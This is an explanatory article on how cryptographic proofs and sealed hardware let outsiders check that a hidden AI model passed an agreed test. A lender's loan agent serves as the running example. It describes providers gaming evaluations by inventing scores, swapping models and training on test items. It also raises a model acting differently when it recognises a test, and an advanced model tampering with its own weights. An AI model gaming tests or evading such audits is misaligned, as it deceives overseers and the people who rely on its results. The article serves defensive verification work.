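# Proving that a hidden AI model passed an agreed test: cryptographic audits and what they show about intent

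## The problem of trusting a test of a model nobody may see

A cryptographic audit of an AI model lets a company keep the model secret while giving outsiders evidence, which they can check themselves, that this exact model got a stated result on an agreed test. Such audits are needed because the strongest models are closed, meaning that their makers sell the model's answers but do not release its weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it responds. Outsiders who want to know how capable or safe a closed model is depend on results reported by somebody with access. They have to take those results "at face value", as South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) write in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Researchers have proposed two main approaches to this problem, one using zero-knowledge proofs, a tool from cryptography, and the other using sealed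 hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

In an audit of this kind, a provider holds the hidden model and wants others to rely on it, an auditor chooses or runs the test, and a relying party acts on the result. The relying party may be a customer, a regulator, or an AI agent (a program that uses a model to act on somebody's behalf).

In an imaginary loan market, a lender uses an AI agent to decide loan applications and keeps the agent's weights secret. A borrower's agent compares lenders and must decide whether to send one of them the borrower's financial records. It should avoid lenders whose models turn people away without reason. A consumer organisation, acting as auditor, has written a test of 10,000 applications from invented people who all meet the lender's published criteria. Every refusal is therefore unjustified, and the model passes if it refuses no more than 100 applications.

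This test is a behavioural evaluation, meaning that it judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, are also behavioural evaluations, and so is red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour. The rule "at most 100 refusals" is this test's pass condition. A pass condition is an exact rule, computed from the model's outputs or weights, that decides whether the model passes. In a cryptographic audit a computer has to evaluate the pass condition, so a rule such as "treats applicants fairly" is too vague to use.

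### How a published score can mislead

Suppose the lender announces that its model refused only 40 of the 10,000. South and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can invent the outputs, or invent the total and publish no outputs. Misreporting can also be subtler. Yann LeCun, on leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the published results for the company's Llama 4 model "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each result could then be accurate for the model tested, even if no single model had achieved them all.

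The number may also be true of a model that the borrower never deals with. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might quietly swap models. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantized copy, which stores the same weights at lower precision, and a busy service may reroute requests to whatever has spare capacity. Users who see only text have little chance of noticing. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four models from those of their quantized copies, accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. A provider can also substitute only some of the answers, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes as invisible in any single response. That paper offers a statistical test that needs only 200 requests, but the test scores each response against the claimed model, so whoever runs it needs a working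 copy. The borrower's agent has no copy of the lender's model and may get only one answer.

A model can also be prepared for the test, deliberately or not. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a popular set of 500 programming problems drawn from public code. The three models it probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce from memory either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Models that had seen the problems in training were also more likely to solve them, and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

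Volkswagen is the standard comparison for deliberate preparation. Software in some of its cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and weakened the emission controls whenever the car was not on the test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, draw this parallel and add that the AI case is worse, because an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Volkswagen had to build a detector because its cars were in other people's hands.

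### Why the obvious remedies fall short

The lender could publish its weights, and anyone could then rerun the test. But weights are expensive to produce (Bucknall and colleagues put the training cost of the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars), and a competitor who obtained them would have the product without paying to train it. The lender would also lose control over misuse. A fraudster with a copy could keep trying wordings until one got a bad application approved.

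Alternatively, the auditor could send the 10,000 applications through the lender's API, the interface that outside programs use to query the model. The weights stay secret, but the lender sees every question and can train the model on them before the next audit. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* sets out a testing policy for a series of abstract reasoning tests. It labels the tasks used on commercial models "Semi-Private" because sending them to outside APIs may leak them over time. The foundation requires providers to agree to retain no data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that in June 2026 the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because a retention requirement would have exposed the private questions. Even if a provider promises to retain no data, Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify the promise. An auditor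 working through an API also cannot be sure which model produced the answers.

A trusted third party could inspect both the model and the test. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, consider this rarely practical because the inspector would need rare expertise, strong security and access to trade secrets, and in many cases both sides don't trust any one candidate. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators in autumn 2026, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Even if the inspector is honest, the borrower's agent must still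 decide whether to believe the report.

Secure multi-party computation looks more promising in theory. It lets several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own input private, so the lender could contribute the weights and the auditor the questions. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes roughly five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) for a model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. At one token per answer, the 10,000 cases would take about five weeks if run one after another. The method also leaves no proof that an outsider, such as the borrower's agent, can check later.

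### Hashes, commitments, proofs and enclaves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two files that produce the same string. If the lender publishes the hash of its weights file, it cannot later pass off a different file as the same one. South and colleagues' 2024 system for proving benchmark scores attached a hash of the weights to each result.

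A bare hash has a weakness, though. Anyone who guesses the file can hash the guess and compare. Nobody will guess billions of weights at once, but some schemes publish a separate string for each piece of the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about the training of language models, notes that a single row of quantized weights has a small effective range. An auditor who suspected particular values could therefore recompute the row's published string and confirm the guess. The provider can prevent this by mixing in a secret random number.

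With the random number added, the published string becomes a commitment. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as $com = \mathrm{Commit}(m; \rho)$, where $m$ is the secret message, here the weights, and $\rho$ is the randomness. They require two properties:

- **Hiding:** $com$ leaks nothing about $m$.
- **Binding:** nobody can feasibly open the same $com$ to two different messages. To open a commitment is to reveal $m$ and $\rho$ so that others can recompute it.

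A commitment fixes a file and does nothing else. The lender could commit to a file of random digits.

To connect the file with the test, the lender needs a zero-knowledge proof. The prover (the lender) persuades a verifier (the auditor, or the borrower's agent) that a public statement is true by using a secret, the witness, which it does not reveal. In the loan example the public statement consists of the commitment, the 10,000 applications $a_1, \dots, a_{10000}$ and the pass condition. The witness is the weights $W$ together with the randomness $\rho$. The lender proves that it knows $W$ and $\rho$ such that

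$$com = \mathrm{Commit}(W; \rho) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{10000} \mathrm{refuse}_W(a_i) \le 100,$$

where $\mathrm{refuse}_W(a_i)$ is 1 if the model with weights $W$ refuses application $a_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement always succeeds. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a tiny probability of getting a false statement accepted. Luck and colleagues use a stronger version, knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to hold a valid witness. This matters because a short commitment corresponds in principle to a vast number of files, almost all of which nobody could ever find, so proving only that some matching file passes would mean little. Zero knowledge means that the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

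That last property protects only the lender. The applications are in the public part of the statement, so the lender sees the whole test. Bucknall and colleagues criticize the systems of both South and Waiwitlikhit for assuming that the model's owner can see the full audit.

The lender and the auditor can keep their secrets from each other by running the test in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. Allen and colleagues stress that this isolation holds even against the operating system, which can normally inspect every program it runs. The lender's weights and the auditor's questions go in, and only the result comes out. The hardware also produces an attestation, a statement signed with a key held in the hardware, which identifies the software and data that the enclave loaded.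 *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a pilot in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried this arrangement.

Either route can end in an evaluation certificate: a checkable record that a committed model got a stated result on a stated test.

### Five separate questions

Suppose the lender's agent presents such a certificate. The borrower's agent would need several more steps to conclude that the lender treats people fairly, and should take them one at a time.

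1. *Did anyone run the test as described?* The certificate should rule out an invented score, such as 40 refusals where the model really produced 400.
2. *On which model?* The commitment picks out one exact file of weights. A product name does not, since a provider can change the model behind it.
3. *Is that model answering now?* A certificate from March is compatible with a cheaper model in April. The borrower's agent needs something that ties the answer in front of it to the same commitment.
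4. *Was the test any good?* A model that approves everybody would pass this one with no refusals at all, and would also hand out loans that people cannot repay. The lender may have trained on the 10,000 applications, or real applicants may look nothing like the invented ones.
5. *What can anyone infer about aims from a pass?* A model may approve the applications because they meet the criteria, or because they look like a test. The count of refusals is the same. The lender's own intentions are a further matter again.

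Cryptography and sealed hardware were built to answer questions about computation and identity. They can also improve the test itself to a limited extent, for instance by locking the model before anyone draws the test questions. No proof system can prove that the lender means well, because nobody has written a pass condition for that claim.

### What "trustless" means

Much of this literature describes its audits as trustless. Joshua Kroll proposed proofs of this kind in 2015, before today's language models, in work on "accountable algorithms". Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who extended the approach to modern neural networks, call an audit trustless if it needs no third party and no assumption that the provider is honest. The borrower's agent can check a proof of what the computation produced without having to believe the lender or an inspector.

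This is a real gain, but the audit still depends on assumptions. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that their hash function must resist collisions and their proof system must be secure. One version of their system also depends on public parameters that more than 75 parties generated together, at least one of whom must have been honest; another version needs no such setup. Allen and colleagues write that zero-knowledge proofs rest "on cryptographic hardness alone", which fits the version without a setup better than the one with it. Enclaves require more assumptions. The relying party must trust the chip's manufacturer, and must assume that no secrets leak through side channels such as memory traffic and that whoever houses the machine protects it from physical tampering.

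Somebody also has to read the scoring code. South and colleagues mention the need to audit it when a proof reveals only a final accuracy figure and keeps the individual outputs private. If the lender's code counts a blank reply as an approval, the proof will still be valid, but the figure it certifies will be wrong.

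## Proving a test score with a zero-knowledge proof

The public statement has to fix several things besides the scoring code. In the loan example, the lender proves that a model with its committed weights refuses at most 100 of the 10,000 applications. That result also depends on the program that splits each application into tokens, carries out the model's arithmetic and picks an output, and on the rule that decides which outputs count as refusals. If the statement leaves any of these open, the lender can choose whichever version gives the best score.

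South and colleagues write the model as $f(\cdot, W)$, where $f$ is the architecture (the kinds of layers and how they connect) and $W$ is the secret weights. Take a test with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The provider publishes a hash $h$, the model's outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_N$ and a score $s$, and claims that there are weights $W$ for which

$$H(W) = h, \qquad f(x_i, W) = \hat y_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat y_i| .$$

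The score in this version is an average error. For the loan test it would be a count of refusals. Everything here except $W$ can be public. A provider can also keep the outputs secret, and the claim is then that there are outputs of this model that give the score $s$.

### From model to certificate

South and colleagues built their system on ezkl, a toolkit that produces zkSNARKs. These are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth with the verifier, so the provider can publish one and anybody can check it later. The procedure has four steps.

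1. The provider exports the model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, and ezkl translates it into a circuit. Despite the name this is a list of equations, called constraints. They all hold only if every step of the model's computation is correct.
2. A setup step, $\mathrm{Setup}(1^\lambda, W, f) \to (pk, vk)$, generates two keys, with $\lambda$ setting the level of security. The provider keeps the proving key $pk$, which can be enormous, and publishes the verification key $vk$, which takes up a few kilobytes.
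3. The provider runs the model on each test input in the ordinary way, records the values, and makes one proof per inference (a single run of the model): $\mathrm{Prove}(pk, W, x, y) \to \pi$. The proof $\pi$ shows the output $y$ and the hash $H(W)$ openly and hides the weights.
4. The provider packages the proofs for publication.

The recipient of the package checks each proof against $vk$ and confirms that all of them carry the same hash. The recipient should also confirm that the inputs are the agreed ones and that none is missing. If the lender's model refused 200 applications, the lender could drop those 200 and publish 9,800 valid proofs. The pass condition should therefore count an application without a valid proof as a refusal.

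South and colleagues describe three ways of packaging the proofs. The simplest is a bundle, which is a compressed folder of all the proofs and the verification key. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the bundle for the whole test set was less than 100 MB. Anyone can use a bundle to compute the provider's advertised score, or a different score that the provider never advertised. Their example is facial recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much better performance on white and male faces. In the loan test, a bundle would let the consumer organisation see whether all the refusals went to applicants from one district. However, a competitor can use the published outputs to train an imitation of the provider's model.

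The provider can also feed all the proofs into an aggregation circuit, which checks them and produces a single proof that includes all the outputs. The single proof reveals exactly as much as the bundle but takes more computation to produce. South and colleagues think aggregation is useful for posting results to a blockchain, but not very useful for publishing a benchmark score.

The most private option is a custom circuit that checks the proofs, compares the outputs with the correct answers and releases only the score. Competitors see no outputs to imitate, but nobody can look for the pattern by district afterwards. An auditor who cares about districts has to write them into the pass condition beforehand, for instance by allowing at most 100 refusals in total and at most five in any district. Each kind of output and each scoring method also needs its own circuit.

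The test set can stay private too, although whoever makes the proof has to see the questions. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the test set and proving scores against the hash, but they concede that such a result is "information-free in a vacuum". It becomes informative when two models are tested on the same hidden set, or when people trust whoever wrote the questions.

### Why neural networks are awkward to prove

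Proof systems of this kind calculate in a finite field. They use the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and replace each result with its remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, for example, $3 \times 5$ gives 1, because 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which hold a limited number of digits, and round the result of every operation, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. The same model can therefore give slightly different results depending on the order in which a chip adds numbers, or on how many requests the server is handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects all the later ones. Solberg (2026) concludes in *Sable* that a proof needs a precisely defined integer function in place of the floating-point model. Sable, a proof system from MoonMath.ai, uses 8-bit integers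 for the weights and for the inputs to matrix multiplications, and it specifies every rounding step.

A prover could also cheat by swapping numbers that leave the same remainder, such as 5 and $p+5$, because an equation that holds for one also holds for the other. In Sable, $p$ is about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 540 million, which is below $p$, but other steps of a language model would exceed it. Sable splits those steps into smaller ones and gives every equation a bound that keeps both sides below $p$. Some earlier systems use primes so large that no intermediate value could reach them, which makes each operation slower.

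Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation, is comparatively easy to prove. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and the sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose $g$ is a polynomial in $n$ variables and the prover claims that its values over all $2^n$ combinations of zeros and ones add up to $c$. In the first round the prover sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open. The verifier checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = c$, picks a random field element $r_1$, and asks the prover to justify the value $g_1(r_1)$ in the same way with the next variable. After $n$ rounds the verifier has only one value of $g$ left to check.

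If the claimed total is wrong, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree on at most $d$ points, so a random point misses the error with probability at most $d/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the size of the field. Over all $n$ rounds, the error goes undetected with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$. Sable draws the random points from an extended field with about $2^{124}$ elements. For a sum of a trillion terms ($n = 40$) and degree 3, this probability is below $2^{-117}$. To avoid interacting with the verifier, the prover computes each "random" point by hashing everything it has sent so far.

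The remaining steps of a network are harder. Between the matrix multiplications, a language model applies functions such as exponentials, which no short equation over a finite field can express. Proof systems handle them with lookup tables. The designer publishes a table of allowed inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is a row of the table. Sable does this by packing each pair into a single number and testing the identity

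$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v \in T} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}$$

at a random $Z$. The $a_i$ are the entries the prover used, $T$ is the table, and $m(v)$ is the number of times the prover used row $v$. An entry missing from the table would put a term on the left that nothing on the right could match.

The one exception is a false entry that the prover uses exactly $p$ times. Its terms add up to $p/(Z-a)$, which is zero because $p$ is zero in the field. A small test model needs too few lookups for this to happen. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model needs about 108 billion lookups, roughly fifty times $p$, so Sable splits them into 103 chunks with fewer than $p$ lookups each.

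#### The integer model is a different model

Converting the model to integers changes its behaviour, which matters for an audit. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the original. The two versions' most likely next token differed at 13.7% of positions in a standard text collection. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Conventional 8-bit versions of the same model lost at most 0.2 points.

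A related model, Qwen3-32B, changed in a way that could not be seen from its score alone. The original began 92 of its 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems in a rambling step-by-step style, while the integer version began 527 that way. A certificate for the integer version therefore applies only to that version, and is little evidence about the lender's service unless the lender also uses that version to answer customers. Solberg wrote a program that serves the integer version. It was about as fast as a conventional 8-bit version with one user, and about a fifth slower at generating text for 32 users at once.

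#### Long answers and secret architectures

A language model writes one token at a time, and in the system of South and colleagues each token is a separate inference with its own proof, so an answer of 200 tokens needs 200 proofs. The provider can make them in parallel because it already knows the whole answer when it starts proving. Sable needs only one proof for the whole answer. Since no token depends on later ones, a single pass over the finished text reproduces the model's choice at every position, and the proof covers that pass.

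The system of South and colleagues also reveals the model's general architecture, such as whether it is a transformer (the design behind today's language models). Commercial providers often keep such details secret. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to hide the number of layers, their width and the number format as well as the weights, but leaves hiding which of several architectures the model uses to future work.

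### What it cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured proving and checking times on models that were very small even for the time. A small image classifier with about 20,000 weights took 3.1 seconds to prove. The slowest example was a version of nanoGPT, a teaching model in the style of GPT-2, cut down to 250,000 weights. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes, and required a proving key of 219 GB, while checking the proof took only 2.69 seconds. The memory needed for the key limited the size of model they could handle.

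For a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers, the proofs would take

$$1{,}000 \times 2{,}781 \text{ s} = 2{,}781{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 32 \text{ days}$$

if made one after another. The 10,000 loan applications would take most of a year, with a model far too small to judge a loan application. More machines would shorten the wait, but each would need room for the key.

### What it costs in late 2026

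Faster systems arrived within months. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues published zkLLM, which hides the weights and, by Solberg's account, took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, also keeps the weights private. It proved a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary 16-core processor, but Solberg could not normalize the result because the paper does not state the number of tokens. *NANOZK* instead proves a language model's inference layer by layer.

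In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), its purpose is to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, while hiding the weights. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, once per model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes about 20 seconds to check.

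At that speed, the loan test is feasible. If each application fits into 1,024 tokens and the model answers with one token, the 10,000 proofs would take about 26 hours on a single chip. They would fill nearly 190 GB, and an auditor with 24 processor threads could check them in two to three hours. The equivalent figure for nanoGPT in 2024 was 322 days, for a model with less than a millionth of the weights. Pogorelec still gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times per chip compared with simply running the model. That would be a heavy burden if every customer's request needed a proof, but a provider makes an evaluation certificate only once per model and test.

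FlashProve also handles one-token answers best. Solberg notes that a proof checks a single token by default, the one the model ranks highest after the prompt. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a longer reply, but against a looser rule. It does not check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a shorter reply. If a test asks the model to write a letter, the provider could cut it off just before the sentence that would have lost the mark.

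FlashProve's designers proved the protocol's properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. No one has formally verified the prover, the program that makes the proofs. A bug in it could not make a correct verifier accept a false score, but it could leak the weights, since secrecy depends on what the prover sends out.

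Sable proves more about each answer than FlashProve but hides less. Its proofs cover every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random choices. On one workstation-class Nvidia chip, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about six cents, and 16,384 tokens in just under seven minutes. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. The proofs are large (135 MB for the shorter text, nearly 350 MB for the longer), and checking them takes 19 to 40 seconds on one processor core.

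Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one opens 153 random places in an encoded copy of the weights, and half of the encoding is enough to work out the rest. Solberg calculates that after $T$ proofs an observer has seen an expected fraction

$$1 - e^{-153T/2^{22}}$$

of the encoding. If the lender made a separate proof for each of the 10,000 applications, it would give away about 31%. A second audit of the same size would bring the total to 52%, and the model would be public. Solberg accordingly offers Sable for open-weight models until hiding layers exist.

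The table lists times measured on hardware that differs from row to row. Every system checks the whole computation except the last, which checks a sample.

| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Hides the weights | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 1 token | 2,781 s | yes | South and colleagues |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2, 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | yes | Solberg |
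| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | not stated | 21.8 s | yes | Solberg |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, one answer token each | 223 s | yes | Solberg |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | no | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | samples from one response | 450 s | intended, security proof unfinished | Song |

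#### Checking only a sample

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) consider full proofs too slow for everyday service because they take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. Their lighter protocol checks samples instead. Song, an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, also uses sampling, but objects to integer versions because providers don't run them. When the integer version and the real service disagree, an honest provider cannot produce a proof, and the failure reveals a little about the hidden model. FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the floating-point service unchanged and checks randomly chosen pieces of its work, allowing for a small rounding error in each.

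If at least half of the computation is bad, each random sample misses the bad part with probability at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability at most $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that tried $2^{64}$ times with fresh randomness would succeed with probability of only about $2^{-41}$. To catch a provider that falsifies a tenth of the work, Song needs 691 samples instead of 105, and proving takes about 6.6 times as long.

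Song chose these thresholds to catch money-saving cheats, such as switching to a cheaper model, which corrupt a large part of the computation. A provider facing an audit has a different motive. It is willing to run the full computation if it can then change a few answers, and the score for a long answer may depend on one word. Song explicitly says the guarantee does not cover small changes to the output. An exact proof of an integer model is therefore safer for a test score, as long as people remember which model it covers.

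#### Forecasts

Some of the field's most attractive figures are still projections. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's proofs by proving, in a second and shorter proof, that the verifier would accept the first. Compressing 10,000 separate proofs into one certified score would require the same technique. Solberg has built and timed only the hashing component, and estimates that the first such layer would add about 10% to the proving time. The layers that would hide the weights do not exist yet. Solberg's estimate should be treated with caution because an earlier model gave a central prediction of 38 seconds for the 4,096-token proof, and the finished system took 92.5 seconds.

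Commercial figures also call for caution. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers the August 2026 launch of Attestable, a company that says it has made such proofs practical. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results from a single H100, and its system accepts at most 16,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) recounts a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on how, over two years, his group and others had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model. Nobody has yet demonstrated real-time proofs for frontier models, but the report calls them increasingly plausible in the coming years.

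### When the answer is free text

So far the score has been easy to compute, because a one-token answer either matches the expected answer or does not. Suppose the consumer organisation also wants the lender's model to write a letter for every refusal, and wants to check whether the letter gives the true reason. No simple equation can grade such a letter, so evaluators commonly use a judge model, a second language model that reads the answer and grades it.

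If the letters are public and the judge is an open-weight model, the lender only needs to prove that its model wrote the letters, because anyone can run the judge. Two honest people may occasionally get different grades because of the same floating-point differences that complicate the proofs. An integer version of the judge would avoid this.

If the letters must stay secret, the grading has to happen inside the proof. Write $V$ for the judge's weights, $g$ for its architecture and $q$ for its marking instructions. For every application the lender must now prove

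$$u_i = f(x_i, W), \qquad v_i = g(q, x_i, u_i, V), \qquad s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{grade}(v_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the letter, $v_i$ is the judge's reply and $\mathrm{grade}$ turns that reply into a number. The judge needs its own published commitment. Song makes this point about any content that comes from another model, such as a summary or a classifier's verdict. The statement must also fix the marking instructions, since a lender that could edit them would simply ask for high marks. And the letter in the first equation must be the same as the letter in the second. With two separate proofs, the lender could have its own model write one set of letters and show the judge a nicer set, unless both proofs refer to a common commitment to the text.

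The judge reads the application, the letter and the instructions, so it usually processes more text than the model under test. If the judge is as large as Llama 4 Maverick and each case fits into 1,024 tokens, proving its grades for 10,000 cases at FlashProve's speed would take at least another 26 hours, and more if it writes long explanations.

Programming tests raise a similar problem. South and colleagues tried their system on a sample of HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short programs and the grader runs them. This is simple with a public bundle, because the person checking the proofs can confirm that the model wrote the code and then run it. To keep the code secret, the provider must prove that each token followed from the ones before it, that the program ran correctly, and that it produced the right output. Proof systems for ordinary programs exist (Solberg mentions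 Jolt), but the provider would have to link such a proof to the proof of the model, showing that both concern the same program without revealing it.

Randomness matters more with free text, because models often choose among likely tokens at random. A lender whose model has a 1% chance of passing the test could run it 100 times and publish a proof of the best run. The chance of at least one pass would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from the weight commitment, the prompt and a number that the client supplies. The lender could still decline to answer until it received a number that led to a pass, so the auditor should issue one number per test and treat a missing proof as a failure.

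## Running the test inside sealed hardware

A zero-knowledge proof keeps the lender's weights secret, but the lender sees all 10,000 applications. An enclave, a sealed area of a processor, can keep both the weights and the applications secret. The lender and the consumer organisation each send in encrypted files, and a program that both have accepted runs the test inside the enclave.

The processor belongs to somebody, perhaps the lender or a cloud company, and an enclave has to protect users from that owner in two ways. It has to stop the owner from reading their data, and from running a different program from the one they asked for and sending back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) separates these two threats.

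### How an enclave earns the parties' secrets

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and the key disappears when the enclave stops. Someone who copies the memory from outside gets only scrambled data.

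The signature covers the software that the computer loads in layers as it starts up, in this order: the firmware, the core of the operating system, the software that manages other programs, and the test program. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs these hashes, called measurements. If the lender changed any layer, for instance to make it copy the loan applications to a disk, that layer's measurement would change.

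The loan test would then go as follows.

1. The enclave starts and generates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
2. The lender and the consumer organisation each send a random number. The enclave replies with an attestation that contains this number, the measurements and the new public key.
3. Each party checks the manufacturer's signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with those of the software it expects.
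4. If everything matches, each party encrypts its secret so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it in.
5. The enclave runs the test, signs the result together with hashes of the weights and the test, and shuts down.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old attestation. If the attestation didn't include the public key, the owner could show the lender a genuine attestation from one machine and then supply a key of its own, and the lender would encrypt its weights for the wrong recipient.

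Software can have the correct hash and still do harm. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the chip had signed its hash. The operating system therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and the programs must not be able to send data to any destination they choose. In the setup Trask and colleagues describe, the machine hashes the software while loading it, so a later change would go unnoticed unless something measured the software again. This casts doubt on their speculation that if an advanced model tampered with its weights or its test program, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt.

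### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines these ingredients into a complete scheme, from preparing a model to answering its users. In the paper's notation, an attestation $A_{in \to out}$ means that the enclave's signature links the hash of some input to the hash of some output.

**Preparing the model.** A provider's model $M$ may be too large for the enclave that will run the audit. The provider can first upload it to another enclave, which makes a quantized copy $M_q$, returns it in encrypted form and publishes an attestation $A_{M \to M_q}$. The attestation shows outsiders that $M_q$ was made from $M$ by a stated procedure, but not how well the score of $M_q$ predicts that of $M$.

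**Running the audit.** The provider uploads $M_q$, and the auditor uploads the audit code $AC$ and the audit data $AD$. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a walled-off space from which neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the enclave's own program. The audit code produces a single aggregated result $R$, and the enclave signs

$$A_{M_q,\,AC,\,AD \to R}.$$

The signature must cover the test result. The paper's text includes the result, but in the pseudocode for this step the signature covers only the hashes of the model and the audit. A programmer who copied the pseudocode literally would leave the result unsigned, and the machine's owner could substitute a better one.

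In this scheme the auditor shares its code and data only with a regulator, so the lender has to let a program it has never read run alongside its weights. A hostile program could try to leak parts of the weights through its result. Allowing only one aggregated result means that very little can leak, but, as with the most private kind of zero-knowledge certificate, nobody can check for a pattern by district afterwards.

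The attestation goes to a transparency log, a public register where anyone can look up the result and the hashes of the model, the audit and the enclave's software. But the log shows only the results that reach it. Schnabl and colleagues' threat model excludes attacks that only block communication, and whoever operates the machine can switch it off. A lender who controls the machine could therefore discard bad runs. The auditor should announce each run in advance and count a missing result as a failure, as with missing proofs.

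When the lender starts serving users, a new enclave downloads the attestations from the log and the lender loads its model. The enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The borrower's agent encrypts its question for this enclave and receives an answer with a fresh attestation, which links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is an unjustified refusal, the borrower can take it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Every session starts in a new enclave with empty memory, so one customer's records cannot appear in another's answer. Schnabl and colleagues concede that people can still extract information about a model by asking it enough questions.

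#### What the prototype did

The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud product that uses ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that do most AI work. Memory was limited, so the team used the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with each weight quantized to 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, ToxicChat (user messages that include attempts to provoke toxic replies), and a set of news articles to summarize. They then repeated the tests on two CPU machines without enclaves and on a GPU, where they used the 16-bit version of the model.

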